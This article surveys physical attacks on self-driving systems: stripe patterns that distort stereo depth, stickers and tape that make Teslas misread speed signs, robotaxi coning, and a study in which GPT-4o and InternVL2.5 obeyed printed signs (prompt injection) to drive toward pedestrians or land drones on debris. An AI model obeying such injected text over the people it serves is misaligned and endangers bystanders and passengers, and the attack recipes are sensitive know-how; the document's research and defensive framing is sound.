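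A standard test of the camera might not reveal any of this. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) points out that such tests often use a flat target with an artificial texture that is easy to match, and so miss large, sporadic errors.

### Turning the nuisance into an attack

Researchers had attacked stereo matching before 2026, and at least one earlier attack used stripes. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes an attack that shines two strong lights at the cameras. The software mistakes the glare from the two lights for a single object and reports an obstacle close ahead. *DepthVanish* (2025) is closer to the Florida work. It describes a patch whose stripes and texture were optimised together. The patch fooled two deep-learning models, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, as well as an Intel RealSense camera in real conditions.

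Bhupathiraju and colleagues showed that an attacker can finely control the apparent distance of real obstacles with simple repeating patterns, without optimisation or sophisticated machine-learning techniques. The attacker therefore does not need to read the model's weights or train a surrogate model. For the finest control, they would want to know the cameras' focal length, the gap between the cameras and the distance to the target. They could measure the focal length on a camera of the same type, but the distance changes while a car is moving, so an attack tuned to fractions of a pixel may work only for moments at a time.

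Simple patterns may also transfer better, meaning they work against more models than the one they were designed on. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* found that, across nine models, patches optimised pixel by pixel transferred poorly, while simple repeated patterns did better. This is plausible because stripes make the images themselves ambiguous, which affects every stereo model, whereas an optimised patch relies on the flaws of one model.

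The Florida and Japanese team tested a wide range of systems:

- two widely used matching algorithms, BM, which compares blocks of pixels, and SGBM, which also discourages abrupt jumps in distance between neighbouring points
- three deep-learning models, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch
- SGM-DDC, a model that combines stereo images with lidar
- two commercial stereo cameras, the ZED2 and Intel's RealSense D435, which belongs to the series covered by the white paper

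The deep-learning models had a weakness similar to that of the older algorithms. On the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle seem up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. These are the largest errors, and typical ones may be much smaller. The Intel white paper warns mainly of obstacles that seem too close, which tend to make a machine stop. Obstacles that seem too far away are more dangerous. In the invented example, a car that needs 15 m to stop would brake when an obstacle seemed 15 m away but was really 7.5 m away.

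The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The following vehicle's system judged part of the car to be closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular self-driving framework. The team used a real vehicle at a controlled test site, and used the driving simulator CARLA to show that the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. The demonstrated harm is a needless emergency stop, which could cause a rear-end collision. The university says drones and ground robots could also manoeuvre suddenly or collide.

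A small, well-placed pattern can be enough to make a stereo camera misjudge distance, so this attack is easier to carry out than the one in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2025), which used an optimised camouflage over an object's whole surface. For the same reason, ordinary objects could cause the error by chance. Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, stresses that the errors can happen naturally and calls the matter a safety problem. Unlike KataGo's flaw, this one already occurred in ordinary use, and its cause was in the manufacturer's own documentation. The attacker chooses the spacing of the stripes and puts them on the back of a car in traffic instead of along a fence.

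Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and built their own, which uses the similarity scores of competing matches to detect and suppress false distances. For the older algorithms, it is a software change that recognises repeated patterns and prevents the system from choosing a wrong match. For the deep-learning models, the team altered the models themselves. Rampazzi contrasts this with training a model on more examples of troublesome patterns, the approach that left KataGo vulnerable to new kinds of ring. Addressing the cause seems more promising, but the real test would be an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows that the defence uses similarity scores might make the stripes slightly irregular, so that the wrong match scores clearly higher than the others.

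### Would tracking or another sensor catch the error?

A car tracks objects across many pairs of images, so its software could reject impossible changes in distance. If the parked car in front appears to jump from 15 m to 10 m between two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart, it would have to be moving at 540 km/h. But a cyclist who swerves into the lane also produces a sudden, nearer obstacle, and waiting to make sure it is real delays braking. A car doing 40 km/h covers 5.6 m in half a second (15 frames), so waiting long enough to outlast the demonstrated attack would delay every genuine emergency stop by more than a car's length.

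Tracking helps even less when the stripes are already there as the object comes into view. If the software makes the same wrong match in every frame, the false distance changes smoothly. Suppose a car approaches a parked one at 40 km/h and always measures its distance as two-thirds of the true value. The gap seems to close at about 27 km/h, so the parked car plausibly looks like one driving slowly ahead. The robot builder on the Luxonis forum had turned on smoothing over time and a check that compares the left-to-right match with the right-to-left one, but the grilles still produced ghost obstacles.

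Lidar and radar are better placed to detect the error because they time an echo instead of matching stripes between two images. How much they help depends on how the car combines the readings. A model that merges lidar and stereo into one estimate can still let the wrong match through. The University of Florida reports the same fundamental weakness across the sensors, algorithms and models its team tested, including one that merges lidar and stereo. Keeping the two estimates separate shows when they disagree, but the car then has to determine which is right. In 2022, Miroslav Pajic, an engineer at Duke University, considered stereo cameras a promising check on lidar, according to Duke's *WARNING*, but noted that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the two agree. Carmakers may have made progress since.

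The effect of stripes alone depends on how the car resolves a disagreement between the stereo camera and the lidar. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports a close obstacle, stripes can cause a needless stop, but they can't hide an obstacle that the lidar detects. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, stripes alone can't cause needless stops, but they can delay braking by making an obstacle look far away to the camera, even when the lidar measures its distance correctly. Since hitting something is usually worse than stopping needlessly, a designer would tend to accept the needless stops. The Florida team demonstrated stops of this kind.

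Lidar can also fail under attack. The University of Florida (2022) reported that lasers could hide pedestrians from a lidar, and Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes false lidar points that match the camera image, which fooled systems that combine the two sensors. Such attacks require lasers and precise timing. If a car acts on a warning from either sensor, an attacker must defeat the lidar and the stereo camera at the same time to hide an obstacle, which is far harder than putting up stripes.

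## Road signs altered or written to mislead a car

Cars usually read speed-limit signs with a camera and a neural network, sometimes checked against a digital map. Lidar can be used to check a stereo camera's estimate of the distance to a wall, but it can't normally read the number on a sign. Road signs also stand unguarded beside public roads, so anybody can put a sticker on one. Researchers have deliberately altered signs since about 2017, but their results are easy to overstate because most of the experiments fooled a model and only a few involved a car.

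### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known experiment, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network labelled it a 45 mph speed-limit sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). The network was a *classifier*, a model that assigns a picture of one object a label from a fixed list, here 17 common American road signs. The researchers had built the network, so they had white-box access to it.

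Developers train a classifier by adjusting its weights until its error on the training pictures is small. An attacker who has the weights can do the reverse, keeping them fixed and adjusting the picture until the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. On a computer, changes too faint for a person to notice are often enough. Such faint changes tend to disappear in printing or in the noise of a camera, so Eykholt and colleagues looked for one visible pattern that made the following total as small as possible:

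λ × (size of the pattern) + (colours a printer can't reproduce) + (average error over many views)

The factor λ (lambda) sets how much the search favours small patterns. "Error" means how far the classifier's output is from "Speed Limit 45". The researchers averaged this error over photographs of the sign from various distances and angles, and over artificially cropped and brightened copies, so a pattern that worked from only one spot scored badly. They also confined the pattern to a few patches on the sign that could pass for graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

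In the lab, the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet. Some margins were thin. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, it gave the speed limit a probability of 37 per cent and the stop sign 31 per cent. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while a phone filmed it, and the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted for 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, wrongly classified the sign as a speed limit in 80 per cent of the lab positions and 87.5 per cent of the sampled frames.

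The phone in this experiment only recorded, and the researchers manually controlled how each frame was cropped around the sign before the classifier received it. With rougher, partly random cropping, the success rate against the first classifier averaged about 70 per cent. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* later described the study as having tricked a self-driving car, although no car misread a sign in the experiment.

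### From a classifier to a car

A car needs a *detector*, a model that both finds the sign in the whole camera image and labels it. A reply to the sticker experiment, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), appeared within months. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites it as having demonstrated the claim in its title. Meanwhile, Eykholt's team reported that an improved version of their method did fool a detector, YOLO.

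After a driving system detects objects, other software tracks them from frame to frame, predicts their movements and plans the car's path. Any of these stages can keep a detection error from affecting how the car drives. The tracker may keep following an object through a few frames in which the detector missed it, and missing a distant object matters little if the detector finds it in time for the car to brake.

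Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks on the AI in self-driving cars and defences against them in their survey, *SoK*. Only about a quarter of the work they counted had tested the effect on the driving as a whole. For attacks on camera-based object detection, the most studied kind, the share was 7.4 per cent.

Researchers ran stop-sign attacks in simulation under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector and for the complete driving system were quite different and often contradicted each other. An attack's success rate against a detector is therefore a poor guide to how often a car would drive past the stop sign.

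### A strip of tape and two Teslas

The security company McAfee did make a car misbehave. Its *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work, which began with stop signs and a webcam connected to a classifier. The researchers moved on to speed-limit signs because cars at the time did not brake for stop signs on their own. They targeted a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, which read signs with a Mobileye camera system built on the EyeQ3 chip. They could not read the model's weights, but they could show the cars any sign they liked.

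Stickers designed using the webcam classifier as a surrogate model worked on the Teslas almost immediately. The display showed 85 mph for a 35 mph sign. The team then removed stickers to find out how many the attack needed, and found that one short strip of black electrical tape on the first digit was enough for the camera to read 85. The research took a year and a half, but anyone could copy the resulting attack from a one-sentence description.

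The wrong reading affected the car's speed because Tesla let drivers set their cruise control to the limit the car had read. When the driver switched cruise control on with a double tap of the lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. Fortune (2020) notes that the trick required a certain sequence of steps. MIT Technology Review reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, the difference between the two limits, but McAfee explains that its testers braked well before the car reached the target speed. The video stops at 50 mph, according to *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020).

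Before McAfee, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported attacks that consistently misled a commercial product in real driving conditions, without access to the model's weights. McAfee's attack also made a car change its speed.

Stumpf estimates that about 50,000 Teslas had the flaw. He points out that their cruise control kept its distance from the car in front, so the tape could not send a Tesla into stopped traffic. Other carmakers also used the EyeQ3, and he puts the possible total at up to 5.7 million vehicles, but nobody appeared to have tried the tape on those. Without such tests, the larger total is a poor measure of danger, since a car that only displays the speed limit can't accelerate because of it.

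McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the flaw in the autumn of 2019, more than four months before publishing. Both companies thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to repair the cars already on the road. MIT Technology Review reports that Tesla said it would not fix the issue in that generation of hardware, and Steve Povolny of McAfee said owners could not upgrade to the newer hardware. Unless Tesla later fixed it, any of those cars still in use have the flaw. In a very limited test, the tape did not affect a 2020 vehicle with a newer Mobileye camera. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras by then.

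Mobileye did not accept that the tape was an attack. A spokesperson suggested that the altered sign would fool a human too, and said that the camera was not designed for autonomous driving, which would also rely on maps and other data. The point about maps is a good one, because hardly any American road has an 85 mph limit and even a crude plausibility check would have rejected the reading. The comparison with human drivers is weaker. Many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it, according to McAfee, and a driver who did misread the number could still tell from the houses and junctions that 85 mph was too fast.

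Publication raised K, the probability that a willing attacker knows the flaw, to practically 1 for this trick. Yet Povolny told Fortune it was "quite improbable" that anyone would use it before cars became truly autonomous. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 cars pass the sign every day and two of them are affected Teslas. If one driver in a hundred switches on cruise control in the right way at the right moment, the tape causes one unwanted acceleration every 50 days, and the driver can still brake. An attacker targeting a particular driver would not have to wait for a Tesla to pass by chance, but would still depend on that driver's habits.

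### Testing published attacks on newer cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested newer cars to see whether the Teslas had been unusually easy to fool or typical of the market. (The lead author, Ningfei Wang of the University of California, Irvine, is not the Wang of the Go experiments.) The team borrowed or rented four of these five cars, all from model years 2023 and 2024: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers do not reveal which car produced which result.

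They tested *hiding attacks*, which use stickers to stop a system from reporting a sign that is there. They rebuilt three published attacks, including a version of Eykholt's method, and prepared each on two publicly available surrogate models. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed-limit signs (one could read both), which gave five targets and 30 combinations (3 attacks × 2 surrogates × 5 targets). The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the sunny roof of a parking structure.

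Two of the 30 combinations (6.67 per cent) worked, whereas the original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6 per cent. Both were attacks on the same car's stop-sign recognition, and each succeeded in all three runs. That car read the altered speed-limit signs correctly.

Reported transfer rates barely predicted which attacks would work. Eykholt's method had the lowest reported rate, 18.9 per cent, and was one of the two that succeeded. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, failed against every car tested, although its inventors had previously fooled a commercial vehicle with it.

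Three runs are too few to settle whether any one combination works, since an attack that works half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight. But 28 combinations failed in all of their runs, 84 in total, so probably few of them work half the time. The researchers also judged success by what appeared on the dashboard, and did not test whether a car would drive through a junction. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate seems high, since it counts all sales of five brands based on one model from each of four.

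### Why a brief glimpse of the sign can defeat an attack

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars stored a sign once they had detected it. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object about three seconds after losing sight of it, but these systems kept the sign until the car had passed its position.

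Storage makes hiding attacks harder. The attack has to work during the whole approach, because one second of correct detection can be enough for the car to store the sign. The opposite holds for an *appearing attack*, which makes a system report a sign that isn't there and needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach consists of m short periods, in each of which the attack works with probability x, independently of the others:

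Chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

Chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

If an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working in each of five periods, a hiding attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time, because it must work in all five, and an appearing attack succeeds 97 per cent of the time, because it needs to work only once. Earlier papers usually averaged success over all frames, which conceals this difference. When Wang and colleagues re-measured Eykholt's method with white-box access, it hid the stop sign in 57 per cent of frames on average, but they calculate that it would defeat a system with storage only 6.6 per cent of the time. It worked in every frame beyond 25 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a single detection is enough for such a system to store the sign. The success rate of the best of the three attacks dropped from 87 to 45 per cent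 when storage was taken into account.

These calculations may underestimate the attacker's chance of success. The stickers, the camera and the light stay much the same throughout an approach, so success in one period makes success in the next more likely, and the product xᵐ is too low. In the six successful runs on the roof, the attack must have worked all or nearly all the way to the sign.

Storage doesn't fully explain the results on the four cars. The researchers fooled only one car, which was one of the three that stored signs. The car that didn't store them resisted all six combinations of attack and surrogate, so something else must have protected it.

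The low speed could matter too. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If storage defeats hiding attacks, the cars on the roof had far more chances to detect the sign than they would have in traffic, and some of the attacks that failed there might work at normal speed.

The team did not test appearing attacks on the cars. For one published attack, they calculated an average success rate of 64 per cent against models that the attacker had not seen, compared with 12 per cent for the hiding version of the same attack. A false stop sign could cause a needless stop, as the striped patterns did, while a false speed limit could make a car drive too fast. McAfee's tape replaced one reading with another, so it was neither a hiding nor an appearing attack. On a car that stores signs, the tape's effect would depend on whether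 a later reading overwrites the first.

### Printed words as commands

The classifiers and detectors in these experiments can only attach labels to signs. A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in words. Some researchers want to use such models for driving because they may cope better with situations that nobody foresaw in training, such as a construction worker holding a handwritten sign. But a model that can read that sign can also read one held up by somebody who wants the car to crash. Security researchers use the term *prompt injection* for text that an outsider places where a model will treat it as an instruction.

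In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed instructions could mislead models on three tasks: choosing a car's next action, choosing a roof for a drone's emergency landing, and finding a police car from a drone. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, whose weights are public. The driving images were real street photographs with signs added digitally, and the drone images came from simulators.

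The table shows the share of images for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. None of these images were used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 81.8 per cent of driving cases and 72.8 per cent of landing cases on the images used to design the signs. For finding a police car, the paper's summary gives a figure of up to 95.5 per cent, but its detailed results show 92.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 92.5 per cent for InternVL2.5. InternVL2.5 chose the attacker's action in a third of the driving images without a sign, so adding the sign raised the rate by only about 18 percentage points.

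With pedestrians on the crossing, GPT-4o's decision was still to stop when the sign read "Go Onward" or "Proceed", but it changed to go when the researchers changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign. Because not every sign worked, they automated the search for ones that did. A second language model suggested phrases and received feedback on which had worked, and an optimiser then selected the best combination of phrase and colours.

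Wording mattered more than colour. When the sign was meant to make the car proceed, GPT-4o obeyed well-chosen phrases 66 per cent of the time in plain colours and 84 per cent in optimised colours. For landing, optimised colours raised the rate from 26 to 73 per cent. Poorly chosen words in optimised colours worked 6 per cent of the time for landing and never worked for finding the police car. In single examples, GPT-4o also followed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which could keep some bystanders from noticing what a sign was for.

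Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker with grey-box access, though they call it black-box. The attacker also knows the task and the operator's written instructions to the model. This knowledge helped in the police-car task, where the researchers fitted an ordinary car with a sign that closely matched the description the drone had been told to look for.

Access to the weights, by contrast, brought no significant gain. The researchers also tried a conventional patch of pixels computed with white-box access to a third model, LLaVA. In the landing task, the patch succeeded 10 per cent of the time when it covered 5.5 per cent of the image, and 40 per cent when it covered almost two thirds. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but against a model that can read text, a few ordinary words may work better than a pattern calculated from its weights.

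The only physical vehicle in the study was a small robot car. A second robot blocked its path, so the right answer was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o answered "proceed" for 4 per cent of the photographs from the car's camera. This rose to 88 per cent with a printed sign on the second robot and 93 per cent with the sign beside the path. InternVL2.5 was harder to mislead, with its rate rising from 17 per cent to 54 and 42 per cent respectively. In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as a reason to think it was safe. In a flight simulator, a sign diverted a drone to a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs.

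None of these tests used a production vehicle. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones could be harder to mislead, or easier if they are better at reading an attacker's sign.

The flaw is hard to fix because it is closely tied to the ability that makes these models attractive. Removing all text from the images would also remove the construction worker's sign. Burbano and colleagues note that a household device can learn whose commands to accept, but a car on a public street has to deal with strangers. They conclude that the system must decide whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. A simpler program that doesn't read text could do part of this. In the driving examples, GPT-4o still identified the pedestrians correctly while it followed the sign, so a fixed rule against driving towards people could have overridden its decision.

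### Less knowledge, but no more demonstrated danger

The table compares the four experiments by what the attacker needed to prepare the attack and by the worst effect on a production car.

| Experiment | What the attacker needed | What the researchers tested | Worst effect on a production car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2017 | the model's weights | two classifiers of their own | none |
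| McAfee, 2020 | a surrogate model and the car itself | two Teslas from 2016 | acceleration towards 85 mph in a 35 mph zone |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | surrogate models | four cars from 2023 and 2024 | a stop sign missing from one car's display |
| Burbano and colleagues, 2025 | queries to the model and its written instructions | two vision-language models and a robot car | none |

The knowledge an attacker needed fell from a model's weights to phrases in ordinary language, though not steadily. Someone copying McAfee's tape in 2020 needed to know less than Burbano's attacker, who had to know the operator's instructions. The demonstrated danger to real cars did not rise as the knowledge needed fell. The most alarming result is McAfee's 2020 one, on cars that were already four years old. The broader test of newer cars found far less danger than the original papers suggest, and printed commands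 have so far misled only models, simulated drones and a robot car. That would change if carmakers let a vision-language model choose a car's actions with nothing to overrule it, and an attacker would then need very little knowledge.

Researchers disagree about how much access a realistic attacker has. Eykholt and colleagues justified using the weights partly by arguing that an attacker could reconstruct a close approximation of a car's model. Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that there is no effective general method for doing this to commercial sign readers. Yet two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assumed white-box access. If Wang and colleagues are right, much of this research assumes access that real attackers don't have, though it may still be useful as a worst-case test.

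A realistic attacker can, however, rent the car, show it chosen signs and look at the dashboard. This is a slow form of grey-box access. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each, or about 20 runs an hour. At that pace, a search like the one that found KataGo's flaw would take far too long, so both McAfee and Wang's team prepared their stickers on surrogate models and used the cars only to see which ones worked.

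An attacker who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping may be able to do so for longer by putting stickers on the stop sign than by removing it. Removing the sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and endangers human drivers too, but people would probably notice that it was missing and report it. If stickers mislead only the software, human drivers keep stopping and nobody has a reason to replace the sign, so the stickers can stay in place for weeks. The attacker gains little from this while a driver is watching the road, but considerably more if the car has no driver.

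## Robotaxis and people who have learned how they behave

A robotaxi is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. When its software can't interpret something on the road, or calculates that it might hit a person, the car stops and waits. This habit is sensible, but it is also a flaw. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, explains in KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* that software can make such cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious, and that in some cases they then fail to drive normally even though it is safe.

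Robotaxis often stop where they block others, even when nobody is attacking them. In 2023, San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars got in the way of rescue operations, for instance by blocking firehouse driveways. An attacker can choose which car stops, where and for how long, for example by standing in front of it. The car stops because it has correctly detected the person, so the attacker doesn't have to make it misread anything, as someone who alters a road sign does.

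### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In the summer of 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission was deciding whether Cruise and Waymo could run robotaxis in San Francisco at all hours. Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars and for public transport, objected to the use of the city as a testing ground, and its members began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis. Each car stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. Neither company answered NPR's questions about why this worked. The software probably treated the cone as an obstacle in the road and had no rule for a cone on the car itself.

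The group called its campaign the "Week of Cone". According to Fortune (2023), its video told viewers to find a cone, place it gently on the hood and make sure the car was empty, and said "anyone can do it". The video disappeared from TikTok, but people kept sharing it elsewhere, and TechSpot reported almost five million views on Twitter. A Mission Local reporter who went out with the activists watched them stop a Waymo and a Cruise within 45 minutes.

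Millions of people had seen how to cone a robotaxi, so K, the probability that a willing attacker knows the flaw, was close to 1. Yet KQED reports only dozens of conings and attributes them to the group itself, so apparently very few viewers tried it. The Hyundai and Kia videos had a much larger effect, perhaps because getting a car to drive is a stronger incentive than getting a photograph of a coned robotaxi.

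Stopping cars with cones is also hard to scale, because each cone stops only one car even though the whole fleet has the flaw. In the activists' experience, a company crew could arrive in as little as ten minutes. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time, and Cruise had 300 at night. If each cone stopped a car for ten minutes, the activists would have needed about 2,400 conings an hour to keep all of these roughly 400 cars stopped. But even one stopped car can do harm if it blocks an ambulance, and an attacker who wanted to block one could choose the street.

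KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that Waymo called the use of cones "vandalism", while Cruise pointed to its free rides for late-night workers. The activists stayed anonymous because it was unclear whether they were breaking the law, and KQED's account mentions no arrests. The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one.

### People who stop the car for other reasons

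Safe Street Rebel told people to leave occupied cars alone, but others have used the same behavior against passengers. One night in January 2026, a man in San Francisco stepped in front of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people. He punched the windows for about six minutes and shouted at them for "giving money to a robot", according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), which draws on a New York Times report. He also tried to lift the car and threatened to kill them.

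The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo's staff told them the company would not guide a car away while someone was standing beside it, and that they were safe as long as the doors were locked, according to World Journal's *Waymo自動駕駛計程車遇抗議人士就停住 受困乘客驚慌*. The passengers could not drive the car themselves. Onlookers began to cheer the man on, he moved a few steps away, and the car drove off. The police arrived afterwards and confirmed the details. Waymo said it regretted the incident and that such cases were rare.

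Waymo has a good reason to lock the controls. A year earlier, a man in Los Angeles had climbed into one of its cars and tried to drive away, and the company explained that its cars do not let people override the driving system. In the Los Angeles Times' *After man tries to drive off in a Waymo* (2025), Waymo also lists as defences evasive manoeuvres, a horn, door handles that fold in during rides, and a loudspeaker announcement that it is calling 911. Of these, the locked doors seem to have helped Fulop most. A car can't take evasive action if it must not move while a person is close by.

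In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo, banged on the windows and demanded that the passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, open the doors. He refused, and they did not get in. He told the New York Times that he had felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet or phone. The car's cameras were also recording.

Some people block robotaxis for fun. In San Francisco's Marina District in 2025, a crowd blocked a Waymo shortly before two in the morning and several men climbed on it, the television reporter Frances Wang (2025) reported in *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco*. At one point, three Waymos were stalled. The first car was empty and not visibly damaged, and police had not confirmed any arrests at the time of her report.

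The most persistent case comes from Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026. A man repeatedly stopped his Toyota in front of the company's cars, put cones around them to trap them, and threw eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that Waymo had recorded about 30 of these incidents by late November and wanted charges in seven. That is roughly one every two or three days in a city with just over 100 Waymos, and the rate depended on how much free time one man had. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that one passenger said he was more shocked than scared and thought the man hadn't noticed him.

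### The Cybercab videos

Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, began paid rides in Austin, Texas, in early September 2026. Within days, a video showed a man waiting behind a pole and jumping into the road as a Cybercab reached him. The car stopped. He ran alongside it and tried again, and a Jeep behind had to change lanes to get past. Carscoops' *PSA* warns that there could have been an accident if the Jeep's driver had not been paying attention.

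The analyst Jesse Cohen shared a video of a man throwing himself in front of a Cybercab, and it passed 1.3 million views in a day. According to Lautier's *Cet homme s'amuse à se jeter devant un Cybercab*, Cohen warned that any attention-seeker could do the same without consequences, delaying passengers and causing accidents. Lautier thinks the car did everything right, and that a human driver would have sounded the horn, wound down the window and perhaps called the police. Auto24's *Не поступайте так* describes another video, in which a man made a Cybercab brake hard and then advised viewers not to copy him.

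People were jumping in front of driverless cars as a prank before the Cybercab existed. Herger (2026) recalls in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* that Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, had a series of videos of people doing this by the end of 2022.

These reports show that people can stop robotaxis at will, and that some passengers have been badly frightened. The money lost is small. Waymo put the cost of the 30 Denver eggings at about $2,000, or less than $70 each. The accounts above from San Francisco, Los Angeles, Denver and Austin include no injured passengers or completed robberies. (People did set fire to Waymos during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, but SFist doesn't say whether the arsonists relied on the cars stopping for them.) It is reasonable to fear that a Cybercab braking suddenly will cause a crash behind it, but no such crash is recorded. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th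 Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes another passenger whom vandals left "helpless and in grave danger", so the January attack was not unique, but a handful of news stories is not enough to estimate how often such attacks happen.

### A game of chicken

Adam Millard-Ball, who studied transport at the University of California, Santa Cruz, predicted a much broader problem in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He expected ordinary pedestrians to exploit cautious cars just to cross the road sooner. He modelled this as the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a summary for city planners, he observed that a good way to win is to be a sociopath who would rather die than swerve, but a self-driving car can't credibly behave like that.

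When a pedestrian and a driver meet at a crossing, each would like to go first, and they collide if neither gives way. Pedestrians usually wait, even where they have the right of way, because they would be hurt far worse than the driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone.

Suppose crossing at once is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0, and being hit is worth −1,000. If p is the chance that the car fails to yield and hits them, stepping out is worth about 1 − 1,000p, which is better than waiting whenever p is below 0.1 per cent.

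| Oncoming car | Chance of failing to yield (invented) | Value of stepping out |
|---|---|---|
| human driver | 5% | −49 |
| driverless car | 0.01% | +0.9 |
| unknown, with half of all cars driverless | about 2.5% | −24 |

Pedestrians hesitate to step in front of a human driver because the driver might not stop. Stepping in front of a driverless car is 500 times safer, so pedestrians go first and the car yields.

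The bottom row of the table shows why it matters whether pedestrians can recognise a robotaxi. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that Millard-Ball's argument assumes they can tell which cars are driverless. If so, stepping out is worthwhile even in front of the first robotaxi in town. Otherwise, it is worthwhile only when the average risk falls below 0.1 per cent, which with these numbers requires more than 98 per cent of the traffic to be driverless. A gold two-seater without a steering wheel and a Waymo with sensors on its roof are both easy to identify.

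The rest of the knowledge takes almost no effort to acquire. The Register (2016) notes that people who don't already know that automated cars defer to them will find out when they meet one. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* compares this with crossing a street in Rome, where residents know how drivers will behave and so walk calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate and dash.

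Millard-Ball thought the result might be streets where pedestrians cross at will and cars move very slowly. He saw some good in this, since it could push planners towards streets designed for walking. Planners could also put up fences and enforce the rules against jaywalking.

### Reasons for doubt

The calculation treats p as a property of the car, but it also depends on the pedestrian. Millard-Ball's own condition is that the car must have enough distance to brake. A car travelling at speed v needs a stopping distance of

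v × t + v² ÷ (2 × μ × g)

where t is its reaction time, μ (mu) is the grip of the tyres on the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a μ of 0.7, a car doing 40 km/h needs about 11 metres. At 20 km/h it needs a little over 3. Anyone who jumps from behind a pole inside that distance will be hit however good the software is. The man in Austin may have concluded from the first stop that the Cybercab always stops, when he had only learned that it could stop from that distance at that speed.

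Law and cameras should also deter people. In the invented units, stepping in front of a driverless car is worth 0.9, so a fine worth 100 would cancel the gain if the authorities imposed it in about one case in 110. That should be easy, because a robotaxi records everybody who blocks it. Recordings were not enough in Denver, where a man had been throwing eggs at Waymo's robotaxis. The police had photographs, video and the man's car, but prosecutors doubted that he had committed a crime because the eggs did no damage. The police were still investigating in early December, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

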